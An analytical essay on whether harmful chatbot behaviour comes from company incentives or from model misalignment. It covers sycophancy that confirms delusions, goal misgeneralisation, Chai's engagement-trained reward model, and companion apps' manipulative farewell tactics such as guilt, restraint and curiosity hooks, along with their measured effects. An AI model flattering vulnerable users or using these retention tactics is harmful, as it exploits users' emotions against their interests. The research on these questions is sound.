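# Company Incentives and Model Misalignment as Causes of Chatbot Harm

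## Two explanations for a harmful chatbot reply

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and is then trained further to act as an assistant. People use chatbots for advice, emotional support and company as well as for work. Users, families and researchers have reported harmful replies that confirmed a delusion, flattered someone into a bad decision or kept a suicidal person talking. Such replies have two possible causes. The company may have chosen a design that brings users back regardless of its other effects on them, or the model may have developed a tendency in training that nobody at the company asked for.

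Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each run a companion chatbot, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant. A man writes to Alder's chatbot that his neighbours are signalling to him through the lights in their windows, and that his sister no longer believes him. The chatbot answers that he notices what others miss, that his sister may never understand him, and that it will always be there to listen. Another man sends the same message to Birch's chatbot and gets an identical answer.

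Alder's chatbot did what the company had directed it to do. Managers had seen that users came back more often when the chatbot praised them, so they told the engineers to reward praise in training and added an instruction never to contradict a user. Birch's written rules, by contrast, forbade the chatbot to confirm a delusion, its trainers marked down replies that did so, and the model passed the company's tests before release. A reader could not tell the companies apart from the two transcripts alone, but could probably do so in an afternoon with the rules, training records and internal messages.

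Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, draw a similar contrast between what developers want and how their models behave. Researchers commonly use "sycophancy" for telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Germani and Spitale would call such a model "complacent" and keep "sycophantic" for people, because a sycophant flatters for advantage and a model has no advantage to seek. However, "sycophancy" can describe a pattern in replies without implying a motive. In their scheme, well-meaning developers can train an agreeable model by accident, since agreement earns good ratings, and developers who want comfortable, loyal users can exploit the same tendency on purpose. Developers who design against agreement get a less agreeable model. The scheme does not account for Birch, which designed against agreement and failed.

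### Company incentive misalignment and model misalignment

Alder's case is an example of company incentive misalignment, in which a company's commercial aims lead it to choose designs that work against its users' interests. A careless design that earns the company nothing does not qualify, because the company must have chosen the design for a commercial reason.

Birch's case is an example of model misalignment, which means that a model has a disposition its developer did not intend, judged by the developer's stated goals. The developer is the company that trains the model, and a disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many conversations. A bizarre reply establishes a disposition if the model gives it to most users in the same state, but not if it occurs once in ten million replies.

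Developers often state on record how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes both. OpenAI says the assistant must never try to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Anthropic does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". But publishing a rule is easy, and a company can do it while rewarding the opposite behavior in training. Scoring rules, instructions to trainers and internal memos are also statements by the developer, and where they contradict the public document, they are probably a better guide to what it wanted.

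*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws the line in nearly the same place. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developers. A system counts as acting knowingly if the reason for the harmful output lies somewhere in the model or its training, where a researcher could in principle find it, even if the model could never put it into words. If the reason lies outside, the paper calls the result a mistake. Its example is a joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. A chatbot that cheers on a user whose distress appears nowhere in the conversation has also made a mistake in this sense. The paper places incentives in a separate category, structural risks, which it leaves out of its scope. By its definition, Alder's model is not misaligned,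 since it does what Alder meant it to do.

Other researchers define misalignment more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant that disproportionately favours the developer at the user's expense counts as misaligned, so Alder's would qualify. The paper lists harm to the user that benefits nobody as a separate kind of misalignment. These categories depend on who gains, not on who intended the behaviour. Birch may well earn money from the flattery it forbade, if flattered users stay longer, but that income would not show that Birch wanted the flattery.

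### The foreseen side effect, and degrees of intention

Few real companies are likely to be exactly like Alder or Birch. A third hypothetical company, Cedar, trains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings because customers stay with a chatbot they like. One of its researchers warns in writing that people give thumbs-up to flattery, but Cedar goes ahead. Nobody there wants the chatbot to confirm delusions. This harmful behaviour is a foreseen side effect, because it follows from a training target the company chose after being warned.

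Market pressure makes this middle case plausible. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes that companies, political candidates and influencers gain from more persuasive text, while the public usually bears the social harm. It reports experimental evidence that optimising a model for market success can unintentionally make it misaligned. Germani and Spitale suspect that uncritical agreement is a predictable result of incentives that favour comfort, and argue that treating it as a technical quirk hides this.

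Commentators have applied the distinction to real companies, though not always in the same way. The blogger Sean Goedecke thinks that incentives are pulling OpenAI towards sycophancy by accident, whereas xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is doing it on purpose. The newsletter jasmi.news calls the sycophancy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, an alignment problem "but not at the model level", arguing that OpenAI could make the model less obsequious and eventually did, so the conflict was between safety and product goals. But a company can remove a behaviour once it has seen it without having known of it beforehand or accepted it.

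Intention therefore comes in degrees, and the degree depends on what people inside the company knew and did.

| Degree | What happened inside the company | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Managers asked for the behaviour, as at Alder | Company incentive misalignment |
| Accepted | Staff had seen the behaviour, and managers released the product anyway because a fix would cost too much | Foreseen side effect, bordering on company incentive misalignment |
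| Foreseen | Somebody warned that the chosen target would tend to produce the behaviour, as at Cedar | Foreseen side effect |
| Foreseeable | Nobody raised it, though published research would have led a careful team to expect it | Model misalignment, with a share of blame for the developer |
| Unforeseen | Nobody inside or outside had good reason to expect it | Model misalignment |

A company can know about a hazard without expecting it to occur. Birch knew enough about flattery to forbid it, but after its tests it had reason to think it had solved the problem, so its case belongs near the bottom of the table. A large company can also belong in several rows at once, because one team may issue a warning that another team never reads.

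### Where a chatbot's behaviour is set

Between a company's wishes and the reply on the screen lie several stages, and different people control them.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. To predict what a character will say, the model must be able to imitate that character, and the collection contains characters of every kind. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the assistant a user talks to is roughly one such character, which later training draws out and refines. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity for each. For one model, they could repeat the analysis on the version from before assistant training, and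 the roles differed in nearly the same main ways. A model apparently learns what it needs to play a mystic or a devoted romantic before any company asks for such a character. The developer has only coarse control over this stage, because it chooses the text but nobody reviews the characters one by one.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, and it is the stage where the developer's wishes shape the model most directly. OpenAI describes its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then gives the model a prompt, rates the replies it produces, and updates the model to make higher-rated replies more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The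 relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, so a developer can encourage flattery for commercial reasons by giving popularity more weight, without explicitly asking for flattery. The developer's control is still incomplete, because raters and users supply many of the scores, which reflect their own tastes.

Next the developer chooses among candidate models. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. Its staff talk to the model at length, and the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives different users different versions and compares their thumbs up and down, their preferences between two replies and their usage patterns. Usage patterns overlap with engagement, which is how much people use a product (measured in time, messages or visits), and with retention, the share of users who come back after a day,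 a week or a month. Choosing among candidates can act like another round of training. If ten candidates differ by chance in how much they flatter, and the company keeps the one that test users like best, it will tend to release a flattering model even if training never rewarded flattery.

After a model is released, control may pass to another company. The operator puts the model into a product and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, while the company behind a small companion app may rent a model it did not train. A new system prompt takes effect quickly, and OpenAI used one as a stopgap after its April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering. A system prompt is also plain text, which makes it about as direct a record of the operator's intentions as an investigator can hope to find.

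A developer can set a chatbot's persona, the character it plays, through training, and an operator can set it through the system prompt. In some products, users write the characters themselves. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes human-like cues and a warm manner as deliberate design choices and links them to corporate incentives. Warmth alone is weak evidence of motive, since a company may choose a warm persona because it sells, because lonely users appreciate it, or for both reasons.

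The model runs inside ordinary software that stores memories of earlier conversations, sends notifications to bring absent users back, and determines when a crisis message appears. The operator controls most of this. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, lists memory, intervention thresholds and engagement settings among the things companies keep discretion over for as long as the product runs. Such features can also amplify a trained tendency. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It can be hard to tell whether a habit comes from training or from the operator's choices. A participant quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* complained that every chat ended with a series of questions, a technique the participant thought chatbots had borrowed from social media. An operator could have asked for these questions in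 a system prompt, or the model could have learned to ask them from raters who liked follow-up questions.

The last factor is the conversation itself. Lu and colleagues tracked how far a model moved from its usual assistant character as a conversation went on. Coding and other bounded tasks kept it close to that character, while emotional disclosures and questions that pressed it about its own nature moved it away. In one test conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, drifted from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers mitigated the problem by keeping the model's internal activity within its normal range. Because the user was simulated, the case cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it does show that the user's words help to cause the reply and that a developer can limit their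 effect. Users themselves have limited power over the outcome. As Lange points out, they cannot inspect the training data or the tests, or check for themselves whether the system works in their interest.

### A badly chosen target and a wrongly learned one

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, classify unintended behaviour by where the training went wrong. Suppose a company trains an assistant to arrange meetings and rewards it for every meeting it books. The assistant may fill calendars with meetings that nobody needs. It has learned to do what the company rewarded, but the company chose the wrong reward. Researchers call this goal misspecification, or specification gaming when they mean the model's exploitation of the flaw.

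Now suppose the company rewards the assistant only when the meeting takes place where the user wants it, and the users during training happen to like restaurants. Later, a user asks for a video call, and the assistant reserves a table. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which gives this second example, attributes the error to the chatbot having learned "schedule meetings at restaurants" instead of "schedule meetings at the user's preferred location". This is called goal misgeneralisation.

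*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea precisely. Training searches for model parameters that score well on the training data. Two settings of those parameters may both score well there yet produce different behaviour on new data. Which one training finds depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is still capable of the intended behaviour in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would bring it out, and its actual behaviour fits some other goal. A chatbot that fails because it is too weak to recognise a delusion does not meet this definition. The definition does not require the model to have desires or any inner representation of a goal.

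One of their experiments used a simple grid world in which an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. When the researchers ran these agents for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. The reward was correct throughout. Something similar might happen with chatbots that companies train mostly on short exchanges and people then use for hours, but this is only a hypothesis because a grid world is very different from a chatbot. Their closest example involving a language model is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of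 being informative even when the information was harmful.

Flattery can arise from a badly chosen target or a wrongly learned one. The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues cites an experiment in which a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. Part of the reason may be that raters had favoured replies that matched their own views, in which case the target was badly chosen. But a developer could also score every reply soundly and still end up with a model that reassures everybody, including the man watching his neighbours' windows, because the training conversations were with people whose worries were ordinary and who deserved reassurance. In principle one can check which it was by looking at how the company's own reward signal scores the harmful reply. The reply earns a high score if the target was badly chosen, but if the model learned the target wrongly,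 it would have earned a low score had anything like it come up in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two can also occur together, when a company sets an imperfect target and the model then generalises badly from it.

This technical distinction only partly matches the one between company and model. A wrongly learned target is model misalignment, but a badly chosen target may be an honest error, a foreseen side effect like Cedar's, or company incentive misalignment, if the company chose engagement as its target for the revenue and was content with the consequences. Shah and colleagues hold that both technical faults are properties of the AI system and that examining the model is therefore enough to assess them. To settle why a company chose a bad target, an investigator also needs evidence about the people who chose it.

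### What depends on the answer

Alder's managers can withdraw their orders tomorrow, but a regulator who wants to prevent a repetition has to change the company's financial incentives. Birch's managers gave no such orders. Its engineers need a training method or safeguard that works, and Birch may have to keep the product away from vulnerable users until they have one. Where developer and operator are different companies, Lange argues that whoever sets the training targets owes users loyalty in setting them, that whoever controls monitoring, revision and intervention thresholds owes them care and good faith, and that companies that share control share the duties. He derives these duties from fiduciary theory, which concerns trustees and others who exercise discretion over someone else's interests, but courts will apply their own tests. A claim that a company chose a harmful design or ignored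 a warning differs from a claim that it sold a defective product, which in some jurisdictions requires no proof of fault. Alder's case teaches nothing new about training methods, because Alder trained for flattery and got it. Cedar's result would add to the evidence that training on user approval is risky. Birch's would worry developers well outside the companion business, because Birch tried to train a harmful tendency out, tested for it, and still released a product that had it.

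## Companion apps: how they earn money and how Chai trained for longer conversations

Companion apps are the obvious place to look for a real Alder, because their makers sell conversation. The longer a user stays, the more chances the maker has to charge them, whereas the maker of a coding assistant gains little when a programmer lingers after the work is done. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. Some of the companies have also described their aims in writing. Chai Research, which runs one of the larger apps, published a paper in 2023 explaining how it had lengthened conversations and got more users to return.

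### How the apps earn money

Rauh and colleagues audited five popular apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Working from a script, they opened accounts, created characters, bought in-app currency and a subscription, and left each app unused for periods of 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. The apps charge in several ways, which do not all reward the same chatbot behaviour.

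A subscription brings in the same amount whether the subscriber writes ten messages a month or ten thousand, so a company that relies on subscriptions has no direct reason to want long conversations as long as customers renew. A daily limit on free messages makes length matter more, because it earns money only from users who want to continue past the limit. In October 2022 Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and the company's paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), shows a spike in conversations of exactly that length.

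Some companion apps charge users for a closer relationship with a chatbot. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that Replika at one point began charging for erotic messages. Nomi let only subscribers create additional companions. A company could also charge for a longer memory. Few people will pay for these features before they care about the character, so revenue depends on attachment. The free version has to make users care while holding back some features.

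Advertising rewards frequent visits. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, so ten short chats would earn more than one long one. When the user closed a chat, a pop-up suggested similar characters to talk to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied six apps and noted advertisements in PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai. All six except Flourish, a wellness app, offered paid extras.

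Features such as pop-ups and message limits are good evidence of what a company chose, because somebody had to write the code for them. Rauh and colleagues count many of these features as dark patterns, which they define as interfaces that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. A chatbot's sentence is weaker evidence of choice, because the chatbot can generate it without anyone at the company having written or even imagined it.

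### Revenue and the cost of a reply

Chai reports that its revenue has grown fast. Chai (2026) announced in February that its annual recurring revenue had risen from $20 million to $58 million during 2025, and in a July press release Chai (2026) claimed revenue of over $100 million a year with a staff of about 15. Simplify's *Chai Research*, a profile on a jobs website, repeats company figures of $80 million in annual revenue for early 2026 and about one billion messages a day, which is about 0.02 cents of revenue per message.

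Holding users' attention does not seem to earn companion apps much by itself. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* that Character.AI, whose users write the characters, had about 20 million monthly users and $30 million in recurring revenue, or $1.50 per user per year. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) repeats a co-founder's claim that those users spent about two hours a day on the platform. Sacra estimates that Replika earns $24–30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, or $12 to $15 per user, and attributes the higher figure to its reliance on subscriptions. These are outside estimates, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

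Every reply also costs money to compute, whereas a social network can show an old video again for almost nothing. A subscriber who chats all day may cost more than he pays. This gives a company some reason to let conversations end, but it can also make replies cheaper, as both Character.AI and Chai have done. Sacra reports that Character.AI halved its cost per token (a short piece of text) in January 2026. Chai (2025) compressed its models while serving 1.2 trillion tokens a day. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system on Chai's platform in which each reply in a conversation came from one of three small models, chosen at random. Over 30 days, the mixture beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computation per reply.

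Cheaper replies weaken a company's main financial reason to let a user stop chatting. They may also carry another risk, because the small models that produce them are probably worse than large ones at recognising distress. The blending test could not have detected this weakness because it measured quality by engagement and retention.

### How Chai turned users' behaviour into a score

On Chai's app, people talk to characters that other users have created, such as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Irvine and colleagues say that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. On its blog, Chai calls retention at day 30 its "north star metric".

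Irvine and colleagues thought paying people to rank replies was slow and expensive, so they used the behaviour of Chai's users instead. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, along with a record of what the user did next.

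The researchers then turned that record into labels. The main rule counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, and as unengaging otherwise. A threshold of two messages worked best. Another rule marked a reply down if the user pressed the button to request a different one. The researchers also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, and the gains were smaller.

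The researchers trained a reward model on these labels. This much smaller model estimates P(y = 1 | reply, conversation so far), the probability that a given reply will count as engaging. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The researchers stayed with four drafts, although sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. Sixteen drafts multiplied the computation needed for each reply, and one added second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

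This process did not change the chatbot's own parameters. If it made Chai's characters more flattering or more dramatic, an engineer who examined GPT-J alone would not have found the reason. The tendency would have belonged to the product as a whole, and Chai could have removed it by switching off the reward model.

Chai measured the effect with A/B tests. In the most informative one, it followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

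| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would keep talking lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Avoiding replies that users rejected brought many more people back, though it hardly lengthened conversations. Conversation length and retention evidently don't always rise together, and a company that cares mostly about retention has some reason to stop annoying its users. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so it is uncertain whether the combined version retained more users than the version in the second row.

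The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and a retention increase of more than 30%. The table supports the retention claim, but the version with that increase lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The 70% figure is not in the results. The largest increase stated there is 54.3%, and part of that came from switching to a differently trained chatbot. With the original chatbot, the increase in the same test was 36.9%. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of some numbers. All the increases are relative, so a 30% rise in retention could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10.

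The averages also leave out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have made the mean unstable. On 25 October 2022, about 1.2% of the platform's roughly 531,000 conversations ran past 500 messages, and 0.1% ran past 5,000. Dependence would most likely show up in the 6,000 or so conversations that ran past 500 messages, which the results on length don't cover.

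The paper helps with the question of causes because it records what the company wanted. Chai chose longer conversations and return visits as its targets and said that commercial firms often aim for retention. This alone does not show company incentive misalignment, since people also return to things that are good for them, and the researchers assumed that users who kept talking were enjoying themselves. They did not test this assumption by measuring wellbeing. The main labelling rule also has a predictable fault. If a reply persuades a distressed user to put the phone down and call a friend, the user stops writing, and the reply gets the same label as a boring one. Chai may not have wanted this result. It is the kind of side effect that Cedar's researcher warned about, although the paper contains no such warning.

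### The death of a Belgian user

In 2023 news outlets reported the death of a Belgian man who had been talking to a character on Chai. Rauh and colleagues cite a report that the chatbot encouraged him to end his life. De Freitas and colleagues cite a Euronews article whose headline connected the encouragement with climate change. Chai's paper, also from 2023, does not show that training for engagement caused the death.

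It is unclear whether the man's chatbot used the reward model. A timeline on Chai's website dates the model's deployment to March 2023, but some users had it earlier in tests while others in those tests had the plain chatbot, and the paper does not show which version he used. Its results, averaged over thousands of people, show that selection lengthened the typical conversation, but not how it affected one conversation with a man in crisis. No test measured how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm with and without the reward model.

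Other explanations are at least as plausible. The underlying model had learned from novels, in which people sometimes sacrifice themselves for a cause, and it may have continued such a story when a real person began one. That would be model misalignment, and it could have happened without a reward model. The character's description may also have contributed.

Chai was better placed than anyone to investigate, because its platform logs all conversations (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*). An engineer could use the logs to make the same chatbot draft new replies at the dangerous points, then check which replies the reward model scored higher. If it consistently scored the dangerous replies higher, that would implicate the training target. If the chatbot produced dangerous replies just as often without the reward model, the target would matter much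 less.

### What Chai has done since

In April 2023 the company published *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), which reports that some moderation can increase retention, while heavy-handed moderation seems to make the experience worse. This is encouraging because, up to a point, moderation can improve both safety and revenue. But a company guided by retention alone would stop adding safeguards once they began to drive users away, even if vulnerable users needed more.

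The safety framework followed in June. Chai screened new characters by running them through thousands of logged conversations and discarding those whose replies an automatic classifier flagged. It still used ratings from users to update the reward model. To track safety across the platform, it measured the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share fell after major updates, and the company concluded that its model was safe to deploy. This is a poor measure of the harms at issue here, because it misses a reply that confirms a delusion in gentle language and probably counts words from a reply that asks directly about suicide. The framework does not mention the Belgian case.

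Chai has since moved to far larger models. Chai's *AI Post Training* names a version of DeepSeek V4 with 1.6 trillion parameters as the base for recent work with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. The Simplify profile reports a 4% gain in 30-day retention from such training. The selection method from 2023 is therefore no longer current, but retention is still one of the company's measures of success. The change matters for tracing the causes of harm, because a tendency learned through reinforcement learning would be part of the model and would remain after the company switched off the scoring.

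In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai, Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI to explain how they protected children, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. In its guide to Chai, eSafety warns that the app's bots may message people who are offline and ask them to come back. In the July 2026 press release, Chai said it was going through Apple's App Store review with its safest version yet, which included a new safety system and more human oversight. The release also describes the product as "designed to be the most engaging social AI".

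### Farewells that keep people talking

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has said they want to leave and the company may want them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

They then audited six apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as a remark about logging off. Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it was manipulative. The abstract describes these as "real farewells", although the farewells were scripted and only the apps' replies were real.

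On PolyBuzz, 59% of the replies were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a mental health app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not require a long relationship with the user.

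The replies used six tactics: telling users they were leaving too soon, implying that the companion would suffer, pressing for an answer, hinting at something worth staying for, describing physically holding the user back, and, rarely, ignoring the goodbye. To test whether these tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative reply taken from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

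| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Further messages | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Companion will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Something worth staying for | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
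| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to messages and starts from a very low base, since every four people who got a polite goodbye sent only about one more message between them. The best tactic added less than a minute and a half. That is still a lot for one sentence, and an app could use it every day. When the researchers repeated this tactic with another 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

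People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They were curious when the companion hinted that it had something left to say, while the other tactics worked mostly by making them angry, so that they wrote back to object. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one answered a companion's repeated pleas by reassuring it. Others compared the companion to a possessive former partner.

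Readers were most resentful when the companion claimed to suffer or held the user back, and after those replies they were also more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued. When the companion hinted that it had more to say, people kept talking longest but were no more resentful than after a neutral farewell. A company that wanted to keep users talking without driving them away would choose that tactic.

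### Designed or learned

De Freitas and colleagues hypothesised that firms include such messages because longer use makes money. They concede that the messages might instead come from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of training, and that the designers may not know how common they are. The chatbots' replies alone don't show which explanation is right. An operator may have told the chatbot to delay departures, a reward model like Chai's may have favoured replies that users answered, or the model may have learned to imitate clingy lovers in fiction. On apps with user-written characters, the character's creator may have asked for a clingy lover.

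Flourish shows that a company can avoid these messages. The paper cites this as support for its assumption that a company's intentions shape what its app does. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, the character it presents and how it earns money, and it may run on a different model, so the comparison cannot show that intention made the difference. A friendly wellness assistant might say goodbye politely even if its makers had never thought about farewells.

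The mix of tactics is some evidence against deliberate design. The tactic that kept people longest without annoying them made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while suffering and restraint, which annoyed people most, together made up about a third. A product team that had tested replies to farewells is unlikely to have chosen that mix. The restraint replies also resemble romantic role-play, in which a stage direction has the companion seize the user's arm, and could easily have come from the training data or a character's description. However, a team that looked only at how long people stayed that day might have kept all of the tactics.

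Of the five apps that used manipulative farewells, Chai had the lowest rate, although its published method should favour them, because a plain goodbye usually ends the conversation and a manipulative reply often gets an answer. The comparison is loose, since Chai had changed its models by 2025 and the other companies may also have trained for engagement. Still, it gives reason not to infer a company's training targets from how its chatbot responds to goodbyes. A better test would give the same model the same user goodbyes with and without the operator's system prompt, then use the company's reward model to score the manipulative and polite replies.

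### Replika and OpenAI

In an earlier case, the companion app Replika was running on a language model from OpenAI in 2020, which made Replika the operator and OpenAI the developer. Demand for the app rose sharply during the pandemic, and many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at the app more closely. Users showed signs of dependence when Replika started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.

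Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. OpenAI had not trained the model for therapy, and this fault did not depend on Replika's prices. Replika made its own commercial decision to charge for intimacy. The same users were exposed to both the model's fault and the charge, so what Replika's managers wanted explains only part of the danger.

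Employees argued about it in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while their opponents believed adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people engaged and coming back had presented risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark is good evidence that people inside OpenAI knew of the general hazard years before the company faced lawsuits over ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about any later decision, because the staff who made it may not have known of the warning, and no one could tell from a warning about companion apps which change to a general assistant would cause harm. The 2021 rule covered only part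 of what worried her, since a companion that never mentions sex can still make a lonely person dependent on it.

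## Instructions written by the company: Meta's chatbot rules and xAI's companion prompts

A company's written instructions for its chatbot are more direct evidence of what it wants than its prices or training targets. In the summer of 2025, Meta's internal rules for its chatbots and what appear to be xAI's prompts for its companion characters became public. The effect of these instructions on users, however, depended on how the models responded to them.

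### How a system prompt sets a persona

A language model does not retain its instructions between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software assembles a single text, the system prompt followed by the conversation so far, and the model continues it with a reply.

Labels inside the text mark who wrote each part. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has five: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for messages from its business customers, user for the user's messages, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a web browser. OpenAI's "developers" are mostly operators, since they put its model into their own apps, and their system prompts carry the developer label. The software attaches the labels, so a message from a user who claims to work for OpenAI is still labeled user. Users typically don't see the system or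 developer messages, and OpenAI notes that users' goals may differ from the operator's.

A description at the top of the text can change the whole conversation, because a text predictor will tend to continue a story about a jealous young woman with jealous lines. Post-training strengthens this effect by rewarding replies that follow the instructions at the start of a conversation. The model learns to apply those instructions throughout the conversation and to play the assistant as whatever character the prompt describes.

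An operator's prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the same model can act as a tax adviser in one app and a girlfriend in another. Comparing the model's replies with and without the prompt can therefore separate the effect of the operator's instructions from a tendency learned in training.

### Whose instructions come first

An operator may tell a chatbot never to discuss a competitor, and a user may then ask about one. Developers train their models to resolve such conflicts by following the higher-ranked instruction. OpenAI's ranking has five levels.

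| Level | Who writes the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in a system message | Root rules |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Root and system rules |
| User | The user, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Any higher level |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Any higher level, even by implication |

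The model is supposed to collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, are replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. Quoted text and tool output normally carry no authority, so the model should treat a command inside a web page like any other text on the page.

The top of the ranking is fairly new. Until September 2025, OpenAI's fixed rules had the same authority as its system messages, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Infobae's *ChatGPT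 ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the same order, in which OpenAI sets the limits, operators direct their apps within them, and users steer within what both allow.

Operators have a lot of freedom under this scheme. OpenAI justifies this in the 2025 text by saying that companies which impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That argument is reasonable for rules that annoy customers, but it doesn't apply to rules that customers like even though they are harmed by them. For example, Alder's order never to contradict a user would probably make Alder more competitive.

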